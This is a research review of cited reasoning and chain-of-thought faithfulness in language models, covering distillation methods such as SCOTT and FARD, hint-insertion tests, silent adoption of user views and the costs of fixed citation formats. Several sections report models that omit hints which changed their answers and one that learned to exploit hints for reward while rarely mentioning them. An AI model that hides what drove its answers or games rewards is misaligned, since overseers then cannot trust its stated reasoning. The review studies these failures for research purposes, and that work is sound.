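In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem before anyone added citations to it. They began by examining the teacher's text. Of 100 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for yes-or-no questions, 42% contained nothing beyond what was in the question, and 37% did not justify the answer. When asked why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 only repeated that it can't. A student can imitate such text without learning to connect the explanation with the answer.

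To get better explanations, Wang and colleagues gave the teacher the correct answer a* and had it choose each token t by the score

P(t | question, a*) + log [ P(t | question, a*) / P(t | question, a′) ]

where a′ is a wrong answer. The logarithm is large for words that become likely only when the teacher has the correct answer in front of it. With this rule, human judges found that 63% of the explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% when the teacher simply chose the likeliest token.

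A student trained on good explanations can still learn a shortcut from question to answer without using the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore had the teacher also explain wrong answers, and trained the student to give the wrong answer after such an explanation. The same question can then have different answers in training, so the student has to use the explanation to choose between them. For example, when asked whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat, the student should answer no after an explanation that the wildcat does not hunt them, and yes after an explanation that it does.

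Each training example begins with a label, "factual" or "counterfactual", so that the student doesn't give wrong answers in normal use. On yes-or-no questions, though, this label allows another shortcut, because the student could just reverse its usual answer whenever it sees "counterfactual".

Wang and colleagues tested whether students relied on their explanations by replacing half the tokens in each explanation with random ones. On a set of five-choice questions, a student trained on explanations written by people lost only 1.1 points of accuracy, so it had largely ignored its own explanations. Students trained on the teacher's explanations lost 12 to 28 points, and those that also had counterfactual training lost 54 to 61. After the largest drop, accuracy was about 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so the random tokens probably disrupted the student's output in other ways too.

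Before the tampering, all of these students scored about 75%, whether or not they used their explanations, so accuracy alone can't show whether a student relies on its reasoning, with or without citations. Larger students were more accurate and relied on their explanations less.

### Citing premises and earlier steps

In *Towards Faithful Multi-step Reasoning through Fine-Grained Causal-aware Attribution Reasoning Distillation*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed fine-grained attribution reasoning distillation (FARD) to make a student model's reasoning more consistent and easier to check. "Causal" in the title refers to how one written step depends on another, not to causal sources in the training data.

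The teacher, Llama 3 70B, receives four worked examples and then solves the roughly 7,000 training questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. It writes 32 solutions to each question, at a setting that makes them vary considerably. Every solution lists the premises, divides the problem into sub-questions, and answers each one in a step that ends with its citations.

In one question, Ginger weaves mats that each take 20 red straws, 30 orange straws and half as many green straws as orange ones. How many straws does she need for 10 mats?

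| Label | Content | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 20 red straws per mat | – |
| f2 | 30 orange straws per mat | – |
| f3 | Half as many green straws as orange | – |
| q1 | How many green straws per mat? | – |
| r1 | ½ × 30 = 15 | f2, f3 |
| q2 | How many straws per mat? | – |
| r2 | 20 + 30 + 15 = 65 | f1, f2, r1 |
| q3 | How many straws for 10 mats? | – |
| r3 | 10 × 65 = 650 | r2 |

Three filters then reduce the roughly 220,000 solutions. A program discards solutions with a wrong final answer and those with a faulty structure, such as a step without citations or circular citations. To keep the rest varied, it compares the solutions to each question by the short word sequences they share, using the Jaccard index, and repeatedly drops one of the two most similar until ten are left. Chu and colleagues trained on the remaining 68,000 solutions.

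None of these filters checks that a step cites everything it used, and one of the four worked examples given to the teacher contains steps that don't. In that problem, a salad has four times as many pickles as cherry tomatoes and four times as many bacon bits as pickles. Step 6 works out that there are 6 tomatoes. Step 7 multiplies the 6 by four to get 24 pickles, but it cites premises 2 and 3 and leaves out step 6. Step 8 multiplies the 24 by four and leaves out step 7 in the same way. Both steps would pass the filters, because the premises they cite exist and come earlier. A teacher that follows its examples closely may well repeat the mistake.

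### Penalising attention to uncited steps

The citations turn each solution into a graph, with an arrow from every cited premise or step to the step that cites it. Chu and colleagues use the graph to train the student's attention to earlier tokens. Let a_pq be the weight that token p gives to token q. For any p, these weights add up to 1. The method groups tokens into segments, where a segment is the question, a premise, a sub-question or a step, and computes

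A_ij = (1/|i|) Σ_{p in i} Σ_{q in j} a_pq

Here |i| is the number of tokens in segment i, so A_ij is the average share of attention that tokens in segment i give to segment j.

A step may attend freely to the original question, its own sub-question, the premises and steps it cites, and itself. The penalty adds up the attention it gives to everything else:

L_reg = Σ A_ij, over every step i and every segment j outside that list

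The full training loss is

L = L_lm + βL_reg

where L_lm is the ordinary next-word loss on the solution and β is 0.01.

A model has many sets of attention weights, because each layer contains several attention heads. With invented weights for one head, the straw-mat solution might look like this:

| Step | Question and own sub-question | Cited segments | Itself | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
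| r1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| r2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| r3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

For r1, "everything else" is f1, the premise about red straws, which doesn't affect the number of green ones. For r2, it is f3 and the earlier sub-question q1. For r3, it is all three premises, r1 and the two earlier sub-questions. The penalty is L_reg = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.45. If the next-word loss were 0.300, the total would be 0.300 + 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.3045. Training would nudge r3 towards r2, which contains the 65 required for r3, and away from the premises.

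Even with the penalty, the citations are not a reliable record of where a step's content came from. The original question contains every premise and is always exempt from the penalty, so the student can read "20 red straws" there while it writes r1. Information also moves between segments in a model's lower layers, so a step that attends only to r2 may pick up traces of f1 through it. If a step omits a citation it needs, as in the salad problem, the penalty discourages the student from attending to the number it has to use.

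The student writes each step's citations after the calculation, much as a model writes the identifier after the answer in source-aware training. The citations therefore can't have guided that calculation and can influence only what the student writes next.

### What FARD gained

Chu and colleagues trained three students and compared FARD with other ways of distilling reasoning from the same teacher. In plain distillation, the student imitates ordinary chain-of-thought. MCC-KD, the strongest of the alternatives on GSM8K, also trains the student to make consistent predictions across different solutions to one question. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, in per cent:

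| Student | Before training | Plain distillation | MCC-KD | FARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.58 | 56.29 | 58.85 | 61.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.65 | 66.38 | 70.51 | 72.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.65 | 70.99 | 76.35 | 77.54 |

Distillation of any kind produces most of the improvement. FARD scores 2.7, 2.1 and 1.2 points higher than MCC-KD, an average of two points. Chu and colleagues describe the gain as 3.0%, which is a relative figure. Mistral's gain of 1.2 points is about 16 of the test's 1,319 questions.

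FARD's advantage is small but fairly consistent. Across nine test sets and three students, it beat every other distillation method in 24 of 27 comparisons. It lost with Llama 2 7B on SingleEQ, a set of simple arithmetic problems (75.8%, against 78.4% for MCC-KD), and with Mistral on ASDiv, a more varied set of word problems (81.5% against 82.6%). The largest loss was on questions about dates, where Mistral scored 50.5% with FARD, 55.3% with a method called SCoTD, and 52.5% before any of this training.

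A FARD citation can mean little outside mathematics. In StrategyQA, one of the nine sets, the questions don't state the facts needed to answer them. One worked example asks whether Aristotle used a laptop, and its premises are Aristotle's dates and the much later invention of computers. A student that follows this pattern writes premises from its parametric knowledge, numbers them, and then cites them. If it gets a date wrong, the citation will point to the student's own error.

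### Whether the citations made the difference

To find out which parts of FARD matter, Chu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The cost on GSM8K, in points, was:

| Part removed | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity filter | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Attention penalty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sub-questions | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The part of FARD that matters most does not depend on citations. The attention penalty, which uses the citations, adds about half a point on GSM8K and 0.8 to 2.5 points on the tests outside mathematics. The number of trainable weights has a larger effect than either part. Raising their share from 2.3% to 16% improved Llama 2 7B by 3.6 points, more than FARD's lead over MCC-KD.

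FARD's gain can't be attributed to its citations, because no run removed only the citations and kept everything else, including the premises and sub-questions. The closest comparison is between FARD without its diversity filter and SCoTD, which keeps correct solutions in ordinary prose. This version of FARD is ahead by 0.8, 3.8 and 2.6 points, so something in its format probably helps. The benefit may come simply from the student writing out the premises before it starts to calculate.

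Chu and colleagues also did not measure how often the citations were right. They read 100 wrong solutions by the 13B student and attributed 40% to faulty reasoning, 35% to misread questions and 19% to arithmetic, but had no separate category for wrong citations. They found that students gave more attention to uncited segments in wrong solutions than in correct ones. Length may explain part of this difference, because the penalty is a sum that grows with the number of steps, and the students made more mistakes on longer problems.

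The best argument for the citations is that they help someone check the work. One problem asks how many boys are present when 5 girls and 4 boys are absent from a school year with 53 boys. The student model computed 53 − 5 − 4 = 44 and cited the premises about absent girls and absent boys. A reader who looks up the first premise can see that the number of boys should not depend on it. The citation exposed the mistake because it accurately showed what the step had used. A second model, given the faulty solution, found the step and corrected the answer to 49. Chu and colleagues show this only through examples. They did not test whether the checker would have done as well with uncited steps, where the subtraction of 5 would still be visible in the calculation.

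A later experiment comes closer to the missing control. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students to answer questions about a passage by first naming the type of question and the fact in the passage that settles it. Another set of students learned from the same questions and correct answers, but with the wrong type and an irrelevant fact. A third set learned the answers alone. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

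| Test | Student | Answer only | Right fact named | Wrong fact named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that overlap in time (CoTemp QA) | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Search-engine queries (MARCO) | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Short puzzles (bAbI) | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
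| | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained to name the right fact did better than those trained to name a wrong one in four of seven cases, but they did worse than students that named no fact in five of the seven. On the puzzles, the Qwen student trained on wrong facts never named a right one yet answered 95.2% of the questions correctly, so it must have found the answers without using the facts it named.

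Bhambri and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that correct reasoning text and correct answers have little to do with each other. On the search queries, both students did best when trained on right facts. On the one test it took, the 8-billion-parameter student also did better with right facts than with wrong ones, though slightly better still with answers alone. The results do show that a small student can write a citation-like line and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it, as SCOTT had found for plain explanations. The same experiment would work for FARD, with one student trained on the original solutions, one on solutions with the citations deleted and one on solutions with the citations shuffled.

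### What a student takes from its teacher

Even if a student can ignore its reasoning, part of what it learns from the teacher is style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses logical connectors, and words that make it sound like a person thinking aloud, about as often as its teacher does.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced individual sentences. They took a trained student's solutions to new problems and fed each one back into three models: the teacher, the student before training and the student after it. Each model assigns every sentence a probability, calculated as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. Comparing the three gives four types of sentence, shown here with invented probabilities:

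| Student before | Teacher | Student after | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | Shared: all three agree |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 | From the teacher |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 | From the original student |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Boosted: both had it, and training made it likelier |

Sentences from the teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output, on average, for three publicly available students, so training had carried over to problems the students had not practised on. Sentences from the teacher were most common early in a solution, where the student analyses the question and plans, and were more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences often checked earlier work or changed direction, habits the students already had in a weaker form. In the two smaller students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong solutions, so some of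 the habits that distillation strengthens may do harm.

These are correlations, but Liu and colleagues also tested the idea in training. When the teacher had produced several solutions to a problem, they kept the one with the most sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the student did. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than when they chose solutions at random. Because the rule counts these sentences rather than measuring their share of the solution, it also favours long solutions, which may account for part of the gain.

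*Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses a method called REDIST, which starts with the student's own attempts rather than a teacher's reasoning. Another model revises those attempts using supplied evidence, on the grounds that a student may struggle to learn from a detailed derivation in a style other than its own.

Liu and colleagues' method traces a sentence to a model, not to a document or a particular training example. It would also be a poor test of cited reasoning. An untrained student hardly ever ends a step with "[f2, f3]", so the method would attribute nearly every cited step to the teacher. This would show that the student had learned the citation format, but not whether it uses the premises it cites.

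### Small models that quote documents

*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning over retrieved text. The training greatly helped models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had trouble interpreting the retrieved text beforehand. A 32-billion-parameter model could do most of this without the training.

In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used even smaller models, called Pleias-RAG, with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters, and added citations. Given a question and up to twenty numbered sources, a model analyses the question, assesses which sources are useful and whether they are sufficient, drafts an answer, and then writes a final version with a source number and a short quotation after each claim. It skips most of these stages for questions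 it classifies as trivial.

Real examples of such work are scarce, so Langlais and colleagues generated them:

1. They drew a passage at random from a large collection of openly licensed text, and a language model wrote a question that the passage could answer.
2. A keyword search found other passages related to the question, which gave the student something to choose between.
3. Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote the reasoning and the cited answer for 4,000 of these examples. Langlais and colleagues shortened the quotations, matched them to their sources and removed the invented ones.
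4. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the 4,000 examples and had it write the rest.

The result was 3.1 million examples, or about 9.5 billion tokens. The passage each question was based on usually came first in the search results, so Langlais and colleagues shuffled the sources in half the examples to stop the student from always favouring the first one. In about 5%, they swapped in an unrelated question to teach the student to refuse. In another 10%, they translated the question or some of the sources.

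The models answer well for their size. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from at least two sources, they scored higher than any other model in the comparison, including several with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a similar set, they performed about as well as models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They did less well on MuSiQue, which has harder questions and twenty sources for each. A language model graded all the answers against the expected ones. Langlais and colleagues report no score for the citations.

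The paper prints two full answers by the smaller model as examples of its ability, but both contain citation errors. One question asks for the 2011 population of the village at the far end of the A5117, a road that starts in Shotwick. The model mistakes the road number for the population, writing that the village, Helsby, had 5,117 inhabitants in 2011 and citing the source about the road. The same sentence then gives the correct figure of 4,972, with a correct citation, so a grader that looks for 4,972 would pass the answer. The quotation about the road also isn't verbatim, because the model has merged two sentences of the source into one.

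The other question, in Italian, asks who first recorded the song that replaced "If You've Got Trouble" in the Beatles' plans for the film *Help!* The song was "Act Naturally", and one of the sources names Buck Owens and the Buckaroos as the first to record it. The model instead credits Lennon and McCartney, but the passage it quotes word for word as support is the one that names Buck Owens.

These two answers can't show how common such errors are, but they show that a student can learn to produce a quotation after every claim without learning to check the claim against it. Langlais and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with a reward for quotations that match their source. This reward could catch the merged sentence about the road, but the quotation about Buck Owens would receive it in full because it matches its source. Quotations are still more useful to readers than bare source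 numbers, since anyone who reads the one about Buck Owens can see that the answer is wrong.

Models this small may have trouble citing their sources. *Citation Failure* (2025) tested how well models cite documents in the prompt when their answers are correct. On questions that need a single document, models with more than 3 billion parameters cited the right one over 95% of the time, while smaller models often failed. On questions that combine several documents, every model left out some of the evidence its answer depended on. Both Pleias-RAG models are well under 3 billion parameters, and all three of their benchmarks combine several documents. Their training may have made up for their size, but confirming that would require a citation score.

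## How cited reasoning compares with ordinary chain-of-thought

Ordinary chain-of-thought requires only a prompt and often improves accuracy without citations. Cited reasoning adds text, so it is worth using only if it is easier to check than ordinary chain-of-thought, or closer to what the model actually did, and doesn't make the answers worse or much slower.

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm:

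| Ordinary chain-of-thought | Cited reasoning |
|---|---|
| The square of the long side is 25 + 144 = 169. | Step 1: 25 + 144 = 169 [question] |
| So the long side is 13 cm. | Step 2: √169 = 13 [step 1] |
| The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. | Step 3: 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 [question, step 2] |

The citations add only a few tokens here. FARD's format adds more. Its solution to the straw-mat problem had nine labelled lines, only three of which contained calculations.

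### When reasoning is faithful

Reasoning is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide this into four requirements, and the triangle solution could fail any of them:

| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer | Changing 13 to 16 in step 2 leaves the perimeter at 30 |
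| Causal dependence: the answer comes from the steps | The model copied "30" from a note in the prompt |
| Completeness: the steps include every important cause | The steps don't mention the note |
| Soundness: the reasoning is correct | Step 1 adds 5 and 12 instead of their squares |

Soundness is the least strict of the four, because a text can accurately describe bad reasoning. The text also does not have to record every internal calculation, as long as it includes the important causes.

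The distinction between supporting and causal sources also applies within a chain of reasoning. Steps 1 and 2 support the answer of 30 even if the model didn't use them and instead copied the number from a note, which would make the note the causal source.

### The hint-insertion test

Researchers can't read a model's causes off its text, so they plant one and see whether the reasoning mentions it. The test has four stages:

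1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the tester records the answer.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose C.
3. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint evidently influenced those.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

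The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It is like citation recall for a single source that the tester knows affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint and questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates of acknowledgment a little, then stopped helping. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned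 them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | Faithfulness rate |
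|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

These rates don't show an improvement on the 2025 results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient, though the model may also have changed. The measured rate depends on the judge even when the outputs are identical. For the expert hint, a method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, much as a citation can appear next to a claim that wasn't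 based on the cited source.

Readers who see only the final answer would also miss most acknowledgements of the hint, which tend to stay in the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without the artificial setup of multiple-choice questions with planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions, even though the two answers contradict each other, and gives a different argument each time.

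### Asking models to name what influenced them

A newer experiment comes closer to citation, because it varies where the influence comes from and asks models to name it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's own views. The same evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is also how search results reach a model. Their main measure is

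silent adoption = F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's view and D is the share of those whose reasoning states a decision to do so. If half the answers follow the view and 60% of those disclose it, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models. Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. This instruction evidently doesn't ensure that a model names the sources that influenced its answer. The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages, so only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models improved as intended.

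The study doesn't show that the evidence caused any particular answer. An answer can match the user's view by coincidence, and a model that ignored the tool result would have had nothing to disclose. Some of the gap may therefore come from cases where models didn't use the evidence.

### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text must leave out most of a network's computation, so it can omit the hint and still describe steps that the model used.

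On three small models, at least 80% of the influenced answers failed the hint test. These failures then went through two removal tests. The first replaces the entire reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the model had been relying on the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. The second test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step, then asks the question again without any written reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases where this test could be used.

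In a further experiment, the models answered each hinted question many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. But a user normally sees only one attempt, and a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its attempts would reach 89% over 16 independent ones. With hints in tags or visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

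The removal tests show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. Such reasoning is still not a full explanation, because Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include the important causes, and a hint that changed the answer is clearly one. Cited reasoning can have two faults, which need different tests. It can leave out a source the model used, which lowers recall and can be detected with the hint test. It can also cite a source the model didn't use, which lowers precision and takes a removal test to detect.

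### What citations add for a checker

Citations can make reasoning easier to check even if they aren't reliable evidence of what caused the model's output. Barez and colleagues describe a typical error in which a model miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next line without comment. A reader could miss this in ordinary chain-of-thought, but if the second line cites the first, anyone who follows the citation will see that the values don't match.

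In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) measured how much identifying the premises of each reasoning step helps a checker find errors. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A language model identifies these premises, then checks the step alone for arithmetic errors and the step together with its premises for logical errors. A program then follows the links to find steps that are valid but depend on a faulty one. If step 2 wrongly gave 16 and step 3 correctly added 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, the method would mark step 2 as the error and step 3 as its consequence. Checking steps against their premises identified errors more accurately than giving the checker all the preceding text, by 6 to 16 points.

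In this experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions as ordinary chain-of-thought, and a second model added the links afterwards. Developers can therefore use links to improve checking without training the first model to cite. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96.8% of the expected premises, but only 69.8% of the premises it named were correct. For checking, an extra premise does less harm than a missing one, which can make a valid step impossible to verify.

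False dependencies are harder to catch when the result is correct and the cited step supports it. Suppose the prompt contains a note that the perimeter is 30, and the model copies that number into step 3 while citing step 2. The arithmetic is right and step 2 supports the result, so every check of the text will pass. If the note had given 32, the checker would have found the error in the sum, but not that it came from the note. Checking citations can therefore expose wrong steps but is poor at showing when the model reached a correct step without using the one it cited.

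### Tying a citation to the computation

FARD's attention penalty is meant to train the model to draw on the steps it cites, by discouraging each step from attending to uncited ones. It doesn't protect against a planted hint, because the hint is in the question, which every step may attend to freely. The penalty also applies only during training, so it makes some false dependencies less likely but can't be used to check whether a given citation is one of them.

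A removal test can, at least in principle, show whether a reasoning step depends on the steps it cites. Suppose step 2 gives a length of 13, and step 3 cites step 2 and calculates a perimeter of 30. A tester could change the 13 to 16 and have the model write step 3 again. If the new perimeter is 33, step 3 depends on step 2, as the citation indicates. If it is still 30, the model took the number from somewhere else or corrected it without saying so. Repeating the test on material that step 3 doesn't cite could reveal a missing citation. SelfCite's reward applies the same principle to sentences in a document, while Zaman and Srivastava removed whole chains or single steps. None of these experiments tested the individual links in a cited chain.

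Such a test would be slow, because a 20-step chain has 190 possible links between steps. It could also miss a real dependency when the same fact appears in two places, since the model can use the copy that remains.

Even a citation that passes a removal test shows only which text affected the answer, not how the model used it. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a precise calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60, but it described its method as carrying digits. Changing 59 to 69 would change the answer under either method, so a removal test couldn't show which one the model used.

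*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read the finished text. Some of what determines an answer is apparently in place before the first reasoning step, so citations to earlier steps cannot capture it.

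### Citing during the answer or afterwards

A model can write its citations along with the answer, or a second pass can add them to a finished draft. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two on four datasets, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, because it covers more of the expected sources with similar correctness. Their headline comparison is between quite different systems, however. The basic retrieval systems, which resemble each other more closely, give a better idea of what timing does:

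| Dataset | Correctness, during → after | Coverage, during → after | Seconds, during → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 31.9% → 34.0% | 34.0% → 62.0% | 6.5 → 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% → 9.3% | 57.7% → 78.0% | 5.5 → 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 28.2% → 27.2% | 80.2% → 81.4% | 4.1 → 10.1 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9% → 67.1% | 70.2% → 75.4% | 3.0 → 2.8 |

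Correctness here is the F1 score of the citations. Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four datasets but lower correctness on three. It was also slower on three of the four, which fits the view in *C²-Cite* (2026) that citing in a single pass is more efficient. The coverage figures need caution, because Saxena and colleagues define coverage in nearly the same words as recall, yet on ALCE the system that cited afterwards had a coverage of 62.0% and a recall of 27.7%.

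Two library specialists also judged samples of the output and found every claim properly backed in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations written during the answer. These figures average over all the systems, so they don't isolate the effect of timing either.

One system in the study, CoT Citation, combined retrieval, chain-of-thought and citations in a single pass. On ALCE it took 17.2 seconds, against 6.5 for basic retrieval with citations, and its correctness was lower (20.5% against 31.9%). It was also two to three times slower on the long documents and the scientific citations, again with lower correctness. The exception was fact-checking, where its correctness reached 93.7% and it took less than half a second longer, although its coverage was only 27.2%. Reasoning step by step before citing seems to have helped where each claim was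 short and had definite evidence.

### What citing does to the answer

Saxena and colleagues had no condition without citations, so their study can't show whether citing makes answers worse. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. Eight models answered questions about videos with ordinary reasoning, then again while citing the seconds of video or audio behind each observation. One hundred questions came from WorldSense, which mostly tests recognition, and another 100 came from Video-MMMU, which requires more reasoning.

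In Wan and colleagues' full results, asking models for citations has no consistent effect on accuracy. On WorldSense, accuracy fell for five models and rose for three, with an average change of +0.3 points. On Video-MMMU, it fell for four and rose for four, with an average change of −0.2 points. Individual models gained as much as nine points or lost as much as six, but with 100 questions many of these changes could be due to chance. The results therefore only weakly support the paper's conclusion that citing tends to lower accuracy on recognition and help with reasoning.

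Timing had a clearer effect on the citations themselves. Wan and colleagues score citations by multiplying their F1 by the share of checkable sentences that have a citation. On WorldSense, adding citations after the answer instead of during it raised the score for seven of the eight models, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 51.7 to 65.2. On Video-MMMU, it lowered the score for all three Gemini models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 41.8 to 36.9. The second pass tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video, creating false dependencies. The four Qwen models improved on Video-MMMU, but their citations during the answer had been so poor that almost any second attempt would have helped.

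A stricter structure increased the trade-off between citation quality and accuracy. When Gemini 3 Flash had to plan its answers on WorldSense as a sequence of small operations, each with its own evidence, its citation score rose by 9.6 points on average and its accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

When a model writes its answer and citations together, it is also hard to tell why scores fall. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) acknowledges that its measurements can't distinguish disrupted reasoning from misplaced citations, or show whether a model reasoned from its evidence or added it afterwards.

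### Whether longer reasoning improves citations

Longer reasoning helps a strong model recall references. For *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), Mobini, Algaba and Ginis asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references from memory for each of 1,000 papers, at low and at high reasoning effort. The share that matched a real publication rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, with gains in every field. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Mobini and colleagues didn't test whether the references were relevant or supported any claims.

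The median length of the model's reasoning summaries grew from 74 words to 248, and the summaries described more checking of authors, titles and other details. But at a given level of effort, summaries that described more checking didn't come with more accurate references, so these descriptions are a poor guide to which references to trust.

When models are given the evidence, the effect of extra reasoning varies by model. In the video experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's citation score on WorldSense rose by 6.1 points from low to high reasoning effort, and its accuracy rose by 7.4. Gemini 3 Flash's citation score fell from 69.7 at minimal effort to 64.4 at high effort.

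Disclosure of influences is just as uneven. In the study by Gema and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's silent adoption fell by 5 to 12 points between medium and high effort, while its reasoning became about six times longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, though its reasoning grew by at most half. Part of the drop for GPT-OSS may occur because the judge has more chances to find a disclosure in a longer text.

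### Whether a fixed format hurts reasoning

Cited reasoning follows a fixed format, and fixed formats can lower accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had ten models solve maths, science and logic problems in free text and in four formats, including JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. The instruction to use a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and software that forces the output to be valid lowered it by another 1.6. Without such software, three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy.

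*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a detailed output format reduces accuracy more when a problem is closer to the model's limit. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% when it had to use a detailed JSON format, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition, though the difference was only seven questions.

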